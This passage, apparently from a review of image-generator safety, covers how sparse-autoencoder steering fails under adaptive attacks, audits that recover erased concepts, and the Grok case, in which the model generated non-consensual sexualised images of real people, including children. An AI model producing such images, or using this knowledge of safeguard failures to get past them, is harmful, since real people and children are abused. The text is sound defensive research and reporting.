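Tan and colleagues used fixed collections of prompts. Cassano and colleagues ran a harder test, which adapts the prompts to the safeguard, on methods that use sparse autoencoders. Their targets were the everyday objects in UnlearnCanvas. The table shows unlearning accuracy in percent.

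| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7 | 34.2 |
| SAeUron's features with patch replacement | 84.6 | 28.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6 | 57.5 |
| SAEmnesia's features with patch replacement | 91.1 | 56.2 |

SAEmnesia's accuracy falls from 97.6% to 57.5%, which makes its failure rate almost 18 times as high. Patch replacement hardly helps here, plausibly because steering and replacement use the same features to detect the object, so neither can act when those features miss it.

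These figures are for objects such as horses and birds, so they aren't failure rates for harmful images. But they show that a very good score on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how a method will perform against someone determined to defeat it.

### What audits find after erasure

Erasing a concept from a model's weights leaves no steering code to bypass, but the erasure may be incomplete. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) tests for this with SAE-Audit, which requires full access to both the original and the edited model. The audit checks whether intervening on the edited model's activations makes the concept reappear, with the weights and prompts unchanged.

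The researchers paired each of six erasure methods with each of 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 pairs, 67 had enough suitable test cases. In about a fifth of all candidate cases, the edited model still drew the concept without any intervention. In the remaining cases, the researchers counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than after a random intervention.

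| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Concept recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 |
| Art styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

Objects and nudity nearly always returned. Styles seldom did, and all five style recoveries were of one painter, Seurat. Results for copyrighted material varied widely. The Stormtrooper returned in all four combinations tested, while Pikachu returned in one of five or six. A concept that did not return may still be recoverable, because another kind of intervention in the same study restored the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner.

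Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory. They ran every audit in two configurations and reported the better result, using test scenes they had already inspected. On its own, one configuration recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations and the other in 37. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images for cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 images, below their threshold for recovery, compared with none after a random intervention. In a small test on FLUX.1 [schnell], the corresponding counts were 11 of 48 and 8 of 48.

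The detector can also count fragments as the whole concept, and some images contained cat fur but no cat. Three people judged a sample of the cat images and found that 10 of 20 showed both a recognisable cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the random intervention.

Their most important caution is that the probe carries information from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A recovered image of a cat may therefore come partly from the probe, so the audit can't measure how much information about cats remains in the edited model.

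This also limits what the audit shows about practical risk. Users of a hosted service have no access to its activations, and anyone who has the original model doesn't need to recover the concept from the edited one. For published weights, Liu and Zhang (2025) report more worrying evidence in *Erased or Dormant?*, where concepts erased with UCE or ESD often returned after a little further training.

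### Harm that depends on context

Better steering would lower all these failure rates, but some harms depend on facts that the image doesn't contain. The same picture of a woman in a bikini may be an ordinary advertisement or an abuse of a real person who never agreed to be shown that way.

The Grok affair shows that a nudity test can miss a lot of this kind of harm. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into the social network X. In late December 2025, it gained a feature for altering photos, and users began asking it to undress people without their consent. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes millions of sexualised images, mainly of women and girls. At least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

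Computer Weekly reports on a study by the research group AI Forensics, which drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the first week. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Someone in underwear or a bikini may show no body part that the usual nudity test flags, so a generator could make many of these pictures and still have an attack success rate of zero.

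Consent is especially hard for a safeguard to establish, because neither the photo nor the request normally reveals it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

Results for adult nudity don't show how well a method prevents sexual images of children. A detector can estimate how old someone looks but can't verify their real age, and even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for these images. Researchers also can't measure that rate in the usual way, by generating images and counting failures, because the images are illegal.

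### Concepts nobody listed

Nearly all the methods in this field start from a list of words, prompts or example images. Tan and colleagues point out that a provider has to keep extending its list, for instance when a celebrity or copyright holder asks for protection. Even if adding a name is easy, someone first has to know that it belongs on the list.

Suppressing a list of names works for celebrities but for almost no one else. Harrison Dupré reports on a lawsuit over Grok, brought by three teenagers in Tennessee, in which the abusers had used one plaintiff's high school yearbook and homecoming photos. No provider would have had her name on a list, and suppressing it would not have helped anyway, because the likeness came from the photos.

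To protect private people, a rule about the type of request is more useful than a list of identities. For example, a service can refuse to edit any uploaded photo of a real person to show them in revealing clothing. This rule also blocks edits that people want of themselves, unless the service can verify their identity and consent.

### Harmless images blocked

Unsafe requests are usually a small minority, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe, and a detector intervenes on 95% of unsafe requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly intervenes on 950 and wrongly on 9,990, so only about 9% of its interventions are justified.

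Tan and colleagues name false alarms as one of the main weaknesses of filters that check prompts or finished images. Steering triggered by mistake usually does less harm than a filter that blocks the request, because the user still gets a picture. But the user may not know that the service changed the picture, which could be worse than a refusal for someone making an anatomical illustration.

A better detector would reduce these errors, but the operator would still have to decide what counts as an error before anyone could measure whether the steering works. For example, a painted nude may be acceptable in a museum's image archive but not in a children's app.

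### Steering among other safeguards

Each type of safeguard acts at a different time and has different information.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Information it can use | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before training | The training images | Images the filter overlooks, and concepts that become a concern later |
| Prompt check | Before generation | The request and any uploaded photo | Indirect wording |
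| Steering | During generation | The prompt, the activations and a blurry estimate of the image | Concepts outside its target list |
| Output check | After generation | The finished image | Consent, and anything its detector fails to recognise |
| Account measures | Across many requests | The user's history, age checks and payment details | First offences and new accounts |

Data filtering is hard to revise because changing the list means retraining the model. It is also incomplete, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced nudity after training on filtered images. The other four methods are easier to update on a hosted service.

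Steering results can make output checks look less useful than they are. An operator could run NudeNet on every finished image, withhold the ones it flags, and reach an attack success rate of zero for nudity without steering. Steering's advantage is that the user may get a usable picture instead of a refusal. It might also prevent unsafe images that NudeNet would have missed, but the standard test can't show this because it relies on NudeNet to detect nudity.

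Combining steering with an output check can help a lot. If steering fails on 7.8% of attempts and the check misses a tenth of those failures, 0.78% get through, and the chance of at least one unsafe image in ten attempts falls from 56% to 7.5%. This assumes that the check catches unsafe images that got past steering as often as it catches other unsafe images. If it misses half of them, perhaps because both safeguards rely on CLIP, the chance is 33%. Using different models for steering and checking should make shared mistakes less likely.

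If a method fails on 7.8% of attempts, stopping a user after three attempts instead of ten lowers their chance of getting an unsafe image from 56% to 22%. A service could detect these attempts by logging each time the steering gate opens. But if the gate opens for 1% of harmless requests, someone who makes 300 of them will trigger it about three times, so an automatic ban after three openings would hit many innocent users. It would be safer to limit openings within a short period, or to have a person review each case before a ban.

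Platforms can also limit the harm after an image has been made. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### What X did about Grok

X's response relied mainly on restrictions around the image generator. On 14 January 2026, it announced several measures, which Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) describes:

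- The Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing. This applied to all users.
- X would block users from generating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where that is illegal.
- Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account.

The first restricts the type of edit, the second depends on the user's location, and the third applies to accounts. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify, but it doesn't establish whether the person in a photo has consented. The rules also left gaps between products. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X says it will sort of crack down*, they differed depending on whether someone tagged the Grok account in a post or used the separate Grok tab.

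Ofcom (2026), which had opened a formal investigation two days before the announcement, welcomed the measures but kept the case open. In June, Wired magazine found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This was a failure to remove images, but it doesn't by itself show that Grok made them after the January restrictions.

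xAI also took action against a user. In July, Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported that the company had sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. A lawsuit may deter others, but it comes after the harm.

By October, X had restricted Grok further, and Ofcom had begun deciding whether the platform had met its legal duties. The News International reports that X had also changed its systems to consistently block pornography for users who had not verified their age. Ofcom then narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

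In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the product with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

Vergnolle traces part of the failure to decisions made before any image appeared. Large platforms in the European Union must assess the risks of their services, yet X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December 2026, but Vergnolle questions whether new rules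 will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the existing ones.
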